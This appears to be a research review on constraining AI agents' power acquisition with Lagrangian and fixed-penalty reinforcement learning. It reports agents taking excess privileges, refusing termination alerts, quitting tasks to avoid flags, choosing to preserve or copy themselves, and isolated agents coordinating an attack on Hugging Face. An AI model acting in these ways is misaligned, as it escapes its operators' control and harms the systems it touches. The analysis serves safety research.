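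The flags may also miss cases. To test the judge's sensitivity, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs, but unprompted cases are likely to be subtler. The reviewers found no missed cases in a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks or in some additional checks, and assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were benign. Finding none in 51 is compatible with nearly 6% of the unflagged tasks being missed cases. That would be about 160 cases, four times as many as the reviewers confirmed. The additional checks would lower this upper limit, but the researchers don't say how many they made. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test.

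The definition affects the results even more than the judge does. In some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert with a valid code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, usually calling them social engineering, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The paper's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but the researchers counted these refusals separately, so they do not affect the rates above. The researchers also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator rights where using them was standard practice. A developer who made either choice differently would get a very different cost.

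Long tasks produced far more flags than short ones. The pattern also held among attempts at the same task, so it doesn't just reflect a few tasks that were both hard and tempting. Within individual models, though, the link was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 and absent for four of the others.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) reports a similar result from a test that defines the minimum necessary privilege more exactly. In each of 544 scenarios, an agent could choose among six tools, three with low privileges and three with high, any of which could do the job. The researchers made low-privilege tools fail temporarily, with messages such as connection errors, and counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones. Six of eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 started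 with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

These rates are much higher than SysAdmin's because the test offers extra privilege in every scenario and makes the alternatives fail. A hurried human administrator might also make many of the same switches. The design has a major advantage for training because the researchers know the minimum privilege needed in advance, so a simple rule can assign the cost without a judge's guess. Yang and colleagues also found that general safety training did not reliably carry over to choosing the least privileged tool, which is further reason to doubt that a harm-based cost model would cover power acquisition.

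### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Real tasks rarely come with a known minimum, so most training would rely on a learned judge or cost model, which makes mistakes. SysAdmin's judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 benign tasks, or 0.4%. That is a good record, and it mattered little while 1.4% of tasks contained real cases. It matters more as training succeeds:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
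|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.8% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 0% | 0.4% | 100% |

The table assumes that the judge catches every real case and that its false-alarm rate stays the same. Suppose the developer sets a budget of 0.3% on the measured rate. Once training has cut real cases to 0.1%, the measured rate is still about 0.5%, so the multiplier keeps rising. Eliminating the remaining real cases would still leave the measured rate at 0.4%, so the policy can meet the budget only by changing harmless behaviour that the judge mistakes for power-seeking.

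An agent can trigger fewer flags by giving up early. Grok 4 Fast, the model with a rate of zero, typically moved on from a hard task after four or five turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition, compared with 75 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. A multiplier that kept rising could train a more persistent agent to give up earlier too.

A developer could instead correct the measured rate before comparing it with the budget. Azarm and colleagues use the formula

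θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the measured rate, q₀ the share of benign tasks that the judge leaves unflagged and q₁ the share of real cases that it catches. With q₀ = 0.996 and q₁ = 1, a measured rate of 0.5% becomes a true rate of about 0.1%, which is within budget.

The correction is accurate only if the estimate of q₀ is accurate. With 11 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.7%, a range several times wider than the 0.1% rate the developer wants to detect. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require labels for about 60,000 benign episodes. The rate may also change during training, because the judge's errors depend on what the policy does.

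Correcting the average cost also does not correct the policy update. The multiplier responds to the average, but PPO lowers the probability of individual flagged actions, and four in five of those flags would still be false. Having people review every flag would address this more directly. At a flag rate of 0.5%, a run of 50,000 episodes would need 250 reviews, which is feasible, but the reviews would not find cases the judge missed.

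A smaller cost model would probably do worse than SysAdmin's judge. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a classifier for each of MACHIAVELLI's power labels, with accuracies of 87 to 90%, but their published scores imply that only 11 to 30% of flags were correct. For physical power, the scores are consistent with a label that applies to about 1.5% of choices and a classifier that flags nearly 12%. They preferred to catch as many cases as possible because a false alarm in a game does little harm, but in constrained training, each false alarm would penalize the model for a harmless choice.

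The shortage of real cases also affects the cost model's zero point. In BeaverTails, more than half of the labelled pairs were unsafe because the prompts came from red-teaming. At a natural rate of 1.4%, 10,000 agent episodes would yield about 140 examples of power-seeking, so developers would probably add staged ones. Mujtaba and colleagues balanced their training data by sampling equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

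If a cost model is trained on Safe RLHF's classification loss alone, its ideal score is the logarithm of the odds that an episode is unsafe. Raising the share of positive examples in the training data from 1.4% to 50% raises every score by about 4.2. An episode that scores zero would then have a 50% chance of being a real case of power acquisition in the training data, but only a 1.4% chance in ordinary use. Subtracting 4.2 from every score corrects this at the start of policy training, but the right correction changes as that training makes real cases rarer.

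### When the agent pays

Safe RLHF scores a finished answer once. Scoring each episode once also has one advantage for measuring power acquisition, because a judge can see whether the agent gave back the power it took. But during training, the cost must then be traced to the commands that caused it, out of perhaps a hundred.

Scoring each step gives more precise feedback, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.4% of steps, and its errors were independent, 7.7% of 20-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm. Long tasks would look worse than short ones even if the agent behaved equally well in both. A judge that sees only the steps so far also can't tell whether the agent will give up its access later.

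The developer also has to decide whether to charge for gaining power or for holding it. Consider an agent that needs root access for steps 5 to 9 of a 20-step task:

| What the agent does | All power gained | Excess gained | Excess held, summed over steps | Excess held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up root after step 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps root through step 19, then gives it up | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
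| Gives up root after step 9, adds its own key at step 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Penalising all power gained, as MACHIAVELLI's sum does, penalises the agent that did nothing wrong. Penalising each step on which the agent holds excess power encourages it to return access promptly, but treats ten careless steps as ten times worse than a lasting backdoor. Penalising only the excess power that remains at the end catches the backdoor but misses the careless steps, when an attacker who took over the agent would have had root access. A sensible cost might combine a small penalty for each step with a large one for any excess power that outlasts the task.

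Some of these rules don't need a learned model. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives costs from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and penalises the policy for each violation. The rule "Every key that the agent adds must be gone before the episode ends" can be written this way, and software could check it against a list of authorised keys. This check would not detect influence over people, because no such list records it.

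### One multiplier or several

The simplest way to add power to Safe RLHF would be to make it a fifteenth harm category and keep one cost and one multiplier, but good behaviour of one kind could then offset bad behaviour of another. Suppose the pooled cost is a toxicity score plus a power score, and its average must not exceed zero. The toxicity score averages −3 because the agent is very polite. The power score is 10 when the agent keeps a root key and zero otherwise. The agent can keep a key in up to 30% of episodes without violating the constraint. If training makes the agent more polite and the toxicity score averages −4, that limit rises to 40%.

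A separate limit on power removes this trade. With the same power score and its own budget of 0.05, the agent can keep a key in at most 0.5% of episodes, however polite it is. Dai and colleagues start from a general framework that allows any number of costs, each with its own threshold, although their method uses only one cost. With several costs, each has its own multiplier, updated by the usual rule from that cost's average and limit. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works this way, and its policy update subtracts each cost advantage weighted by its multiplier.

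Rajput and Vogelstein trained a coding agent with two multipliers of this kind, one for questions and one for turns. The average number of turns in a batch never exceeded 3.33, under a budget of 4, so the turn multiplier stayed at zero throughout. The unused turn budget did not allow the agent any extra questions.

Their method rescales the reward and cost advantages to the same spread before applying the multipliers, which would have a side effect when costs are rare. If a cost advantage mostly reflected whether the judge had flagged the episode, a flag would weigh about twice as much at a flag rate of 0.5% as at 1.8%. Flags would therefore gain weight as false alarms came to outnumber real cases.

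Even with a single cost, the way developers combine different harms affects how harmless the trained model is. Ji and colleagues tried replacing the learned cost model with 14 classifiers, one per harm category, and used either their average or their highest probability as the cost. With GPT-4 judging harmlessness, the model trained on the highest probability beat Alpaca-7B 64.50% of the time and the one trained on the average 59.07%, compared with 82.57% for the model trained on Safe RLHF's learned cost. Averaging dilutes a serious violation. If power were a fifteenth category, an episode given a probability of 1 for a power grab and 0 for every other harm would have a cost of only 0.07. Taking the highest probability avoids this, but a power grab can then add at most 0.1 to the cost of an episode that already scores 0.9 for toxicity.

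Concealment may also deserve its own cost limit. When Mujtaba and colleagues used their classifiers to steer agents in MACHIAVELLI games, power-seeking tended to rise and fall with killing and physical harm, while deception and spying moved in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the games, which often offer lying as the alternative to violence. An agent under pressure to take less power might face similar choices, and a single combined cost would hide an increase in deception that was offset by a drop in power-seeking.

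Separate limits also have drawbacks, since each needs its own labels, budget and estimate of average cost. For power acquisition, that estimate depends on a few flags, most of which may be false positives. Pooling power acquisition with more common harms would give a more stable estimate, but we could learn little about power acquisition from it.

### The state of direct evidence

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no run of PPO-Lagrangian with a cost for power acquisition, on a language model or any other agent, though a company could have done one without publishing it. Most of the results that mention "power" use the word in a different sense. For example, *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO-Lagrangian with a budget for electrical power.

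The nearest published work either uses a Lagrangian constraint or trains against excess access, but not both. Rajput and Vogelstein trained a language-model agent with PPO-Lagrangian, using the number of questions it asked as the cost. A second language model counted the questions, and the count was above zero in a large share of episodes. Yang and colleagues trained agents to prefer low-privilege tools, and report that this substantially reduced unnecessary use of high-privilege ones while preserving general abilities. They combined imitation of good examples with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and used no cost budget or multiplier. Their results show that training can change how much access an agent takes when the minimum it needs is known. It remains untested whether a multiplier could keep access beyond that minimum below a set limit when a learned cost model determines what counts as excess.

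## Adaptive multipliers and fixed penalties

A developer who has defined a cost for power acquisition still has to decide how much reward an agent should give up to avoid one unit of that cost. Safe RLHF sets this amount with a multiplier that it keeps adjusting during training. A simpler alternative is to choose a fixed weight before training, which can lead to the same policy if the weight is right.

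### The case for stating a budget

A security team can discuss a rule such as "at most one episode in 200 may end with access that the task did not need", but would struggle to discuss a penalty of 2.34 points of reward per violation, because a point of reward has no meaning outside the training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue partly on these grounds that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A budget is in the same units as the cost, so it can stay the same when the model or the task changes, whereas the right penalty weight depends on the scale of the reward and on how much the model gains by breaking the rule.

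Fixed penalties also raise a concern about accountability. A developer who lowers a penalty weight to improve performance weakens the safety requirement, but the change looks like ordinary tuning. Raising a constraint's budget from 0.5% to 1% also weakens the requirement, but it does so explicitly.

Finding a good weight can also take several training runs. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. A systematic search for the weight took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In another example, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the tested penalty weights hit the target, but a Lagrangian method did, with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. Both are supervised-learning problems in which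 violations are easy to measure, but a rare power cost is harder to measure.

The right weight also varies a lot in reinforcement learning. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. An adaptive multiplier peaked early, at a quarter to half of that maximum, and then slowly declined.

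### Seven fixed weights

In the best-known comparison on a language model, Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward R − νC, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than Safe RLHF.

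This result is somewhat surprising, because for an ideal learner some fixed weight gives the same policy as the constraint. The best weight may have fallen between the ones the researchers tested. The adaptive run may also have benefited from how its multiplier changed during training, not just from its final value. Safe RLHF also divides its combined score by 1 + λ, while a fixed weight of 100 makes the score roughly a hundred times larger. Unless the researchers also raised β, the KL penalty would hardly have restrained the model at that weight. GPT-4 was the only judge in this comparison, although its judgments elsewhere in the study broadly matched people's.

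The three rounds of training show the appeal of an adaptive multiplier. By the third round the model was already fairly safe, and Dai and colleagues report that training mostly maintained its harmlessness rather than increasing it. The cost limit was the same as in the second round. With a fixed weight, a developer would have had to notice the change and lower the weight by hand.

### When a fixed penalty gives the same answer

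A fixed penalty keeps the training objective constant. An adaptive multiplier adds a second learning process that can become unstable, a problem that *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses with a technique from control engineering. An ordinary fixed penalty also needs no estimate of average cost, so false alarms cannot keep raising its weight, as they can with an adaptive multiplier.

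Ramirez and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty weight equal to the correct multiplier recovers the constrained solution when the problem is convex, which roughly means that blending two solutions never gives a worse result than the average of their scores. They also show that a fixed weight can fail when the problem is not convex. In their counterexample, the task is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, such as 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. But a penalty weight below 1 on sin x leads to 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 leads to 0 degrees, which uses none of the allowance. No fixed weight gives 30 degrees. A Lagrangian method can find it, but only with a damped version of the multiplier update.

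Language models are less exposed to this problem than the example suggests, because a policy can randomise. If one behaviour exceeds the limit and another stays below it, the policy can mix them, and its average reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs. The KL penalty also makes the best policy unique for each value of the multiplier, which removes the tie that the courier firm faced at €0.75 per kilogram. For a neural network, the equivalence is still only approximate.

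In the earlier example of an agent that can keep a root key, with β at 0.5, a fixed penalty weight of 2.34 makes the agent keep the key in 0.5% of episodes. An adaptive multiplier with a budget of 0.5% would also have to settle at 2.34.

Another kind of fixed penalty does not need the exact value. It charges only for the part of the average cost that is above the budget:

maximise E[R] − λ·max(E[C] − b, 0)

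This is called an exact penalty because a finite λ can enforce the constraint exactly. Suppose the city charges the courier firm only for average emissions above 1 kg per delivery. Below that level, each extra kilogram earns the firm €0.75 and costs nothing, so the firm uses its whole allowance. Above that level, each extra kilogram still earns €0.75 but costs λ. The firm therefore sends exactly a quarter of its parcels by van at any λ above €0.75, whether €0.80 or €80. If the city charged for all emissions, the firm would use only bicycles at either price.

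In general, λ has to be higher than the multiplier of the constrained problem, so the developer needs only an upper bound on that multiplier. Sometimes the developer can calculate one. Suppose that reward is the share of tasks completed, the budget is 0.5% of episodes, and the agent can always act without taking excess power. If it takes excess power in 1% of episodes, it can return to the budget by behaving cleanly in half of all episodes, chosen at random. This lowers reward by at most 0.5 and excess cost by 0.005, so it is worthwhile at any λ above 100. The same calculation gives a higher figure for smaller violations, but never more than 200. Ignoring the KL penalty, a λ above 200 would be enough for any agent and any set of tasks that fit this description.

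Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism, since they preserve the stated limit.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of penalty to train a language model. It keeps PPO and Safe RLHF's reward model, but fixes the multiplier λ at 20 instead of updating it. It replaces the cost model with a classifier, trained on 2,500 labelled examples, that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful.

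According to their theorem, if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy's average cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. The proof is by contradiction. If the optimal policy exceeded the budget by more than ε, its penalty would be larger than R_max, so its total score would be negative. A policy within the budget incurs no penalty and would therefore score higher, as long as its reward is not negative.

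The theorem omits that last condition and fails without it. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a harmless answer has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, and the budget is zero. At λ = 1.25, the theorem implies an average cost of at most 0.8. But a policy that always gives the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is higher than the −1 for never giving it, so the optimal policy has an average cost of 1. Doubling the required weight to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

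The corrected theorem still guarantees almost nothing at the weight Pandit and colleagues used, which was 20. Training clips reward scores at 50. If that is R_max, the theorem guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the budget by at most 5, and the cost is a probability, so it can never exceed 1 anyway. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 would require a weight of 10,000. Pandit and colleagues write that they use a moderate weight in practice and do not use R_max to choose it, so the support for their method comes from its experiments.

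The guarantee is also narrower than the word "certifiable" suggests, because it applies only to an ideal optimum that PPO may not reach and to cost as the classifier measures it. Pandit and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for meeting the limit only on average over training, a problem that a fixed penalty avoids. But they acknowledge that their own limit applies to the average cost across answers, not to each answer.

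The experimental results are better. On 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the new model to Safe RLHF for harmlessness in 59.5% of comparisons and for helpfulness in 54.4%, counting ties as half. The researchers also changed the cost model and the penalty separately, and had people judge the answers. They used their own prompts and JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training:

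| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty did better with either cost model, whereas Dai and colleagues found the opposite. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, showed the same pattern on JailbreakBench. But changing only the cost model helped more than changing only the penalty, and the penalty helped most when the cost model was good.

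It is less clear that penalizing only the cost above the budget made the difference. In another test, Pandit and colleagues let λ vary between 3 and 10, and many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. The fixed penalty may have produced safer answers largely because it was larger. The loss of helpfulness also suggests that it was not working as an exact penalty, since raising λ beyond the level an exact penalty needs should not change the best policy.

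One possible reason is the threshold, which is listed in the published settings as −0.4 and −0.5. If these values are taken literally, a cost between 0 and 1 can never meet them, so the penalty would never switch off and would just be an ordinary fixed penalty. If the sign follows Safe RLHF's convention for d, the budget is an average harm probability of 0.4 or 0.5, which is very loose.

Noise could also have this effect, and would matter more for power acquisition. Training switches the penalty on when a batch's average cost is over budget, even if the policy as a whole is well within it. With a budget of 0.5% and batches of 32 episodes, a single flagged episode puts the batch at 3.1%, six times the budget. Every batch with a flag would therefore receive the full penalty, and batches without flags would have nothing to penalise. The method would then act as an ordinary fixed penalty with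 a weight that the developer deliberately set too high. Averaging over many batches would help, but training would take longer to respond to a real violation.

### Fixed penalties on power

The closest evidence on power comes from text games. Pan and colleagues, who created the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, also designed an "artificial conscience" for agents that play its games. For each action a in a situation s, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from then on. A classifier predicts how harmful the action is, and training lowers the estimate by a fixed amount if the prediction f is above a threshold γ:

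Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ·1[f(s, a) > γ]

The last factor is 1 when the prediction is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, the agent favours a flagged action only if it expects that action to earn at least 1 more than the best unflagged one.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents with and without this penalty on ten games, one agent per game. They also tried test-time shaping, which leaves the trained agent alone and changes how it chooses. The final probability of each action is (1 − α) times the agent's own probability plus α times a probability based on an ethics classifier. Power is relative to random play, and points are a percentage of those available:

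| Agent | Power | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 11.98 |
| Trained for points only | 163.67 | 29.67 |
| Artificial conscience | 106.31 | 27.65 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 96.4 | 15.6 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 1 | 87.9 | 11.9 |

The artificial conscience removed 90% of the power above the level of random play while reducing points by only 7%. These games evidently offer many ways to score without taking as much power. But because the labels also count necessary power, the result does not show how much of the reduction was in excess power. The conscience also penalised immoral actions and harm to other characters, which may have contributed to the fall in power. The chosen weights produced the figure of 106.31, since nobody set a limit in advance. The study did not include an agent with an adaptive multiplier, so it does not show whether adaptive multipliers or fixed penalties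 work better.

Test-time shaping reduced power a little further, but the agent lost almost half its points at α = 0.5 and scored no better than random play at α = 1. A likely reason is that shaping does not compare the points an action would earn with the harm it would do. At α = 0.5, the classifier in effect determines half the choices, regardless of how many points are lost. An agent trained with the penalty, by contrast, could learn other routes to a high score. Classifier errors are probably not the main reason for the low scores, because an agent that used the true labels scored only 13.1.

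An advantage of shaping is that a developer can adjust α without retraining. It can also undo earlier training. Deception and killing rose almost to the levels seen in agents trained only for points when Mujtaba and colleagues used shaping to push agents with an artificial conscience towards harm.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed weight on power in PPO training, but they defined power as how much one player could reduce another's reward by acting against it for a single step. Penalizing this kind of power discourages an agent from depending on others but does not directly stop it from acquiring access for itself.

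In one experiment, two cooks can work fastest if one uses a shared pot, but the other could then spoil the soup with a wrong ingredient. With a penalty weight of 0.25, task reward fell from 104.9 to 94.4, and each cook's power over the other fell by about 60%. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. With a weight of 0.0001, task reward fell by about the same amount, while power fell from six figures to below 140. The kitchen and recipes were the same in both versions, but the second weight was 2,500 times smaller because the possible damage was so much larger.

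*Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) studies a system that learns which of seven financial AI agents to assign to each task, and limits how far the system can come to favour one of them. After every update, the system moves any setting that breaks a limit back to the nearest permitted value. It uses neither a penalty nor a multiplier, so the paper has little bearing on the choice between them. In fraud detection, the probability of choosing the favourite ended at 0.942 with the limits and 1.000 without them. In another scenario, the limit made no difference. Direct limits are possible here because the probabilities are settings of the system itself, but a language model has no setting for how much access it will take.

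### Can a developer know the penalty in advance?

The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on whether a developer can find a fixed penalty that still works as the agent's abilities and tasks change. In the root-key example, a weight of 2.34 held the rate of keeping the key at 0.5% when doing so earned 2 extra points of reward. If the agent later learns to use its access better, so that keeping the key earns 3 extra points, the rate rises to 3.6% at the same weight. With β = 0.1, a weight of 2.07 is enough at first, but the same improvement raises the rate to 99%. In either case, an adaptive multiplier would rise by one point and bring the rate back to 0.5%, provided that training measured the violation and ran long enough for the multiplier to adjust.

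An exact penalty gives more room for error. With β = 0.5 and a weight of 5, it would hold the rate at 0.5% both before and after the improvement. If keeping the key came to be worth 6 extra points, the penalty would fail and the rate would rise to 6.9%. A developer can rule this out if reward has a known maximum and the agent can always avoid excess power, as in the calculation that gave a weight of 200. Both conditions are plausible for an agent that earns reward by passing software tests. They are less plausible with a learned reward model, whose scores have no natural maximum, or in tasks where nobody knows the minimum access required.

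Pandit and colleagues write that the right λ depends on the task, and suggest developing adaptive methods that remain stable. One candidate is the augmented Lagrangian, which combines an adaptive multiplier with an extra penalty for violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs it with a network that learns the multiplier by supervised regression, and reports more stable training and a proof of convergence to an optimal policy. This might reduce the need to guess λ, but the multiplier would still depend on accurate measurements of excess power.

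An adaptive multiplier can also respond only to changes during training, because neither it nor a fixed penalty applies to the policy afterward. If deployment tasks make extra access more useful than it was in training, the adaptive multiplier gives no more protection than a fixed penalty that led to the same policy.

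## What a limit on average cost permits in rare episodes

Adaptive multipliers and fixed penalties can both keep an agent's average cost low, but a few episodes can still do great harm. Simple arithmetic gives the number of such episodes that any limit on average cost allows.

### How often a severe episode can occur

Take a power cost that is never negative, and suppose that a share p of episodes each cost m. Even if every other episode costs nothing, the average is p·m, so staying within a budget b requires

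p ≤ b/m

Suppose that leaving behind one unneeded permission has a cost of 1 and taking over a company's network has a cost of 100. If all other episodes have zero cost, an average budget of 0.05 allows a policy to leave behind the permission in one episode in 20, or to take over the network in one episode in 2,000. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove the equivalent result in *Beyond Average Safety* for a language model that loses some of its safety during fine-tuning. For any limit on the average loss, losses above a chosen threshold can occur at any rate below the limit divided by the threshold.

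The bound does give some protection, since a worse episode has to be rarer. Safe RLHF's signed costs weaken that protection because harmless episodes score below zero. If ordinary episodes score −s and severe ones score m, the limit becomes

p ≤ (b + s)/(m + s)

If the limit on average cost is zero and ordinary episodes score −5, up to one third of episodes can score +10. If ordinary episodes improve to −10, that share rises to one half. The stricter limit of −3, which Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, still allows 13% of episodes to score +10 when ordinary episodes score −5.

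A yes-or-no cost, which is 1 if the agent took excess power and 0 otherwise, avoids this offsetting. Its average is the share of episodes with a violation. But with a budget of 0.001 and ten million episodes a day, an agent can still take excess power in 10,000 episodes a day without breaking the limit.

Tests before release can easily miss behaviour that is common at this scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance that at least one of n queries produces some behaviour as

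1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces it. If every episode has a one-in-a-million chance of a power grab, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 0.1% chance of finding one. Ten million episodes would contain about ten.

Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model chose between two actions in an invented scenario. The bad action increased its power, kept it running or moved its weights elsewhere. The researchers tested up to 1,000 prompts and extrapolated from the ten that made the bad action most likely. When none of the tested prompts made the model prefer the bad action, their forecasts of how many untested prompts would do so were typically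 off by a factor of about 11. A simpler statistical model was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that choices in a multiple-choice test may not match what an agent does with real tools.

They also found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause the behaviour. An average rate of 0.1% could mean that every customer faces the same small risk, or that one customer in a thousand uses a system prompt under which the agent takes excess power every time.

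### Where the policy uses its allowance

Training under a Lagrangian constraint tends to produce the second pattern. The multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of cost in every task, so the policy takes excess power mainly in the tasks where doing so adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

Consider again the agent that can keep a root key, with a cost of 1 for keeping it, β at 0.5 and a reference policy that keeps it once for every 100 clean episodes. Suppose now that the key is worth more in some tasks than in others, and that the budget is 0.5%. The formula for the best policy at a fixed multiplier, which Li and colleagues also use, applies to each prompt separately. The average meets the budget when λ is about 3.745:

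| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Extra reward for keeping the key | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| Harder | 9% | 3 | 1% | 0.22% |
| Hardest | 1% | 6 | 1% | 48% |
| All tasks | 100% | | 1% | 0.5% |

Training has halved the average rate at which the agent keeps the key, but in the hardest tasks the rate has risen from 1% to 48%. Those tasks now account for 95% of the keys it keeps. Cutting the budget to 0.05% would still leave the rate in those tasks at about 5%, five times its starting value. With β at 0.1 and the original budget, the agent would keep the key in half of the hardest tasks and almost never in the others.

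This policy earns the most reward for a given number of keys, but some keys are more dangerous than others. Extra access probably earns the most reward in long, difficult tasks on large systems, where it could also do the most damage. If the cost model gives every key a cost of 1, the penalty discourages the most dangerous cases no more than the others.

The calculation assumes an ideal learner and a limit that binds. An agent that can stay below its limit without losing any reward has no reason to reach it. When Rajput and Vogelstein limited their coding agents to an average of 0.75 questions per problem, the agents asked almost exactly that many.

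Setting a separate limit for each kind of task is one way to prevent the concentration. Holding the rate at 0.5% in every row would require multipliers of about 1.34, 3.34 and 6.34. The developer would have to know the kinds of task in advance, and would have far fewer episodes for estimating the rate in the hardest ones.

### Severity, new tasks and shared failures

The bound b/m makes severe episodes rarer only if the cost model gives them a high score, but the scores from learned cost models tend to level off as severity increases. Pandit and colleagues use the probability of harm as the cost, so an answer that is certainly slightly harmful gets the same score as one that is certainly catastrophic.

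The scores from Safe RLHF's cost model have no fixed maximum, but its training does little to encourage very high ones. Raising the score of an unsafe answer from 5 to 10 reduces the classification loss by only 0.007. In their second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the score to help the model generalise. The same increase in score raises that penalty by 0.75.

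The harmlessness rankings can still place a catastrophe above a moderate harm, but they record only which is worse, not by how much. If 99 labellers in 100 say that A is worse than B, the ideal gap between their scores is 4.6, whether A is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Suppose A is a thousand times as bad, B scores 1 and the budget is an average cost of 0.01 per episode. If cost were proportional to harm, the budget would allow A 100 times in ten million episodes. With the 4.6 gap, A scores only 5.6, and the budget allows it about 18,000 times.

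The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If the hardest tasks in the example above made up 10% of the agent's work after release, instead of 1%, the same policy's average rate would rise from 0.5% to 4.8%, almost ten times the budget. A capable agent is likely to face such a shift, because customers will give it harder work and wider permissions once it has done well on easier tasks. Separate limits for each kind of task would be more reliable after such a shift, as long as training covered the new kind of work. Jones and colleagues did not study these shifts. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but note that people may find new uses for models as the models' abilities become clear.

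Finally, average cost does not depend on whether failures happen separately or together. If ten million episodes a day each have an independent 0.1% chance of a power grab, there will be between 9,700 and 10,300 power grabs on nearly every day. If the agents instead work in groups of 1,000, and all the members of one group in every 1,000 grab power together, the average is still 0.1%, but there are about ten coordinated power grabs a day, each by 1,000 agents. Such a group could combine its members' access or keep going after the operator had shut down most of them.

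*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a real case in which OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 already active on the board.

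An agent that joins an attack only after reading messages from other agents can have zero cost in episodes where it acts alone. A training run that scores each agent alone would therefore not detect this behavior.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, tested the effect of "safety compensation", in which harmless answers offset harmful ones. In their example, a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its answers are unsafe. They call such a model "expected safe", and call a model "critically safe" only if none of its answers has a cost above zero.

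To see how this affects training, Peng and colleagues assembled three sets of prompts for Alpaca-7B, the model that Safe RLHF started from. The average cost of the model's answers was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second and below zero on the third. On the third set, the model already met the limit, but nearly half its answers were unsafe. The researchers then trained the model on each set five times with Safe RLHF and five times with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO).

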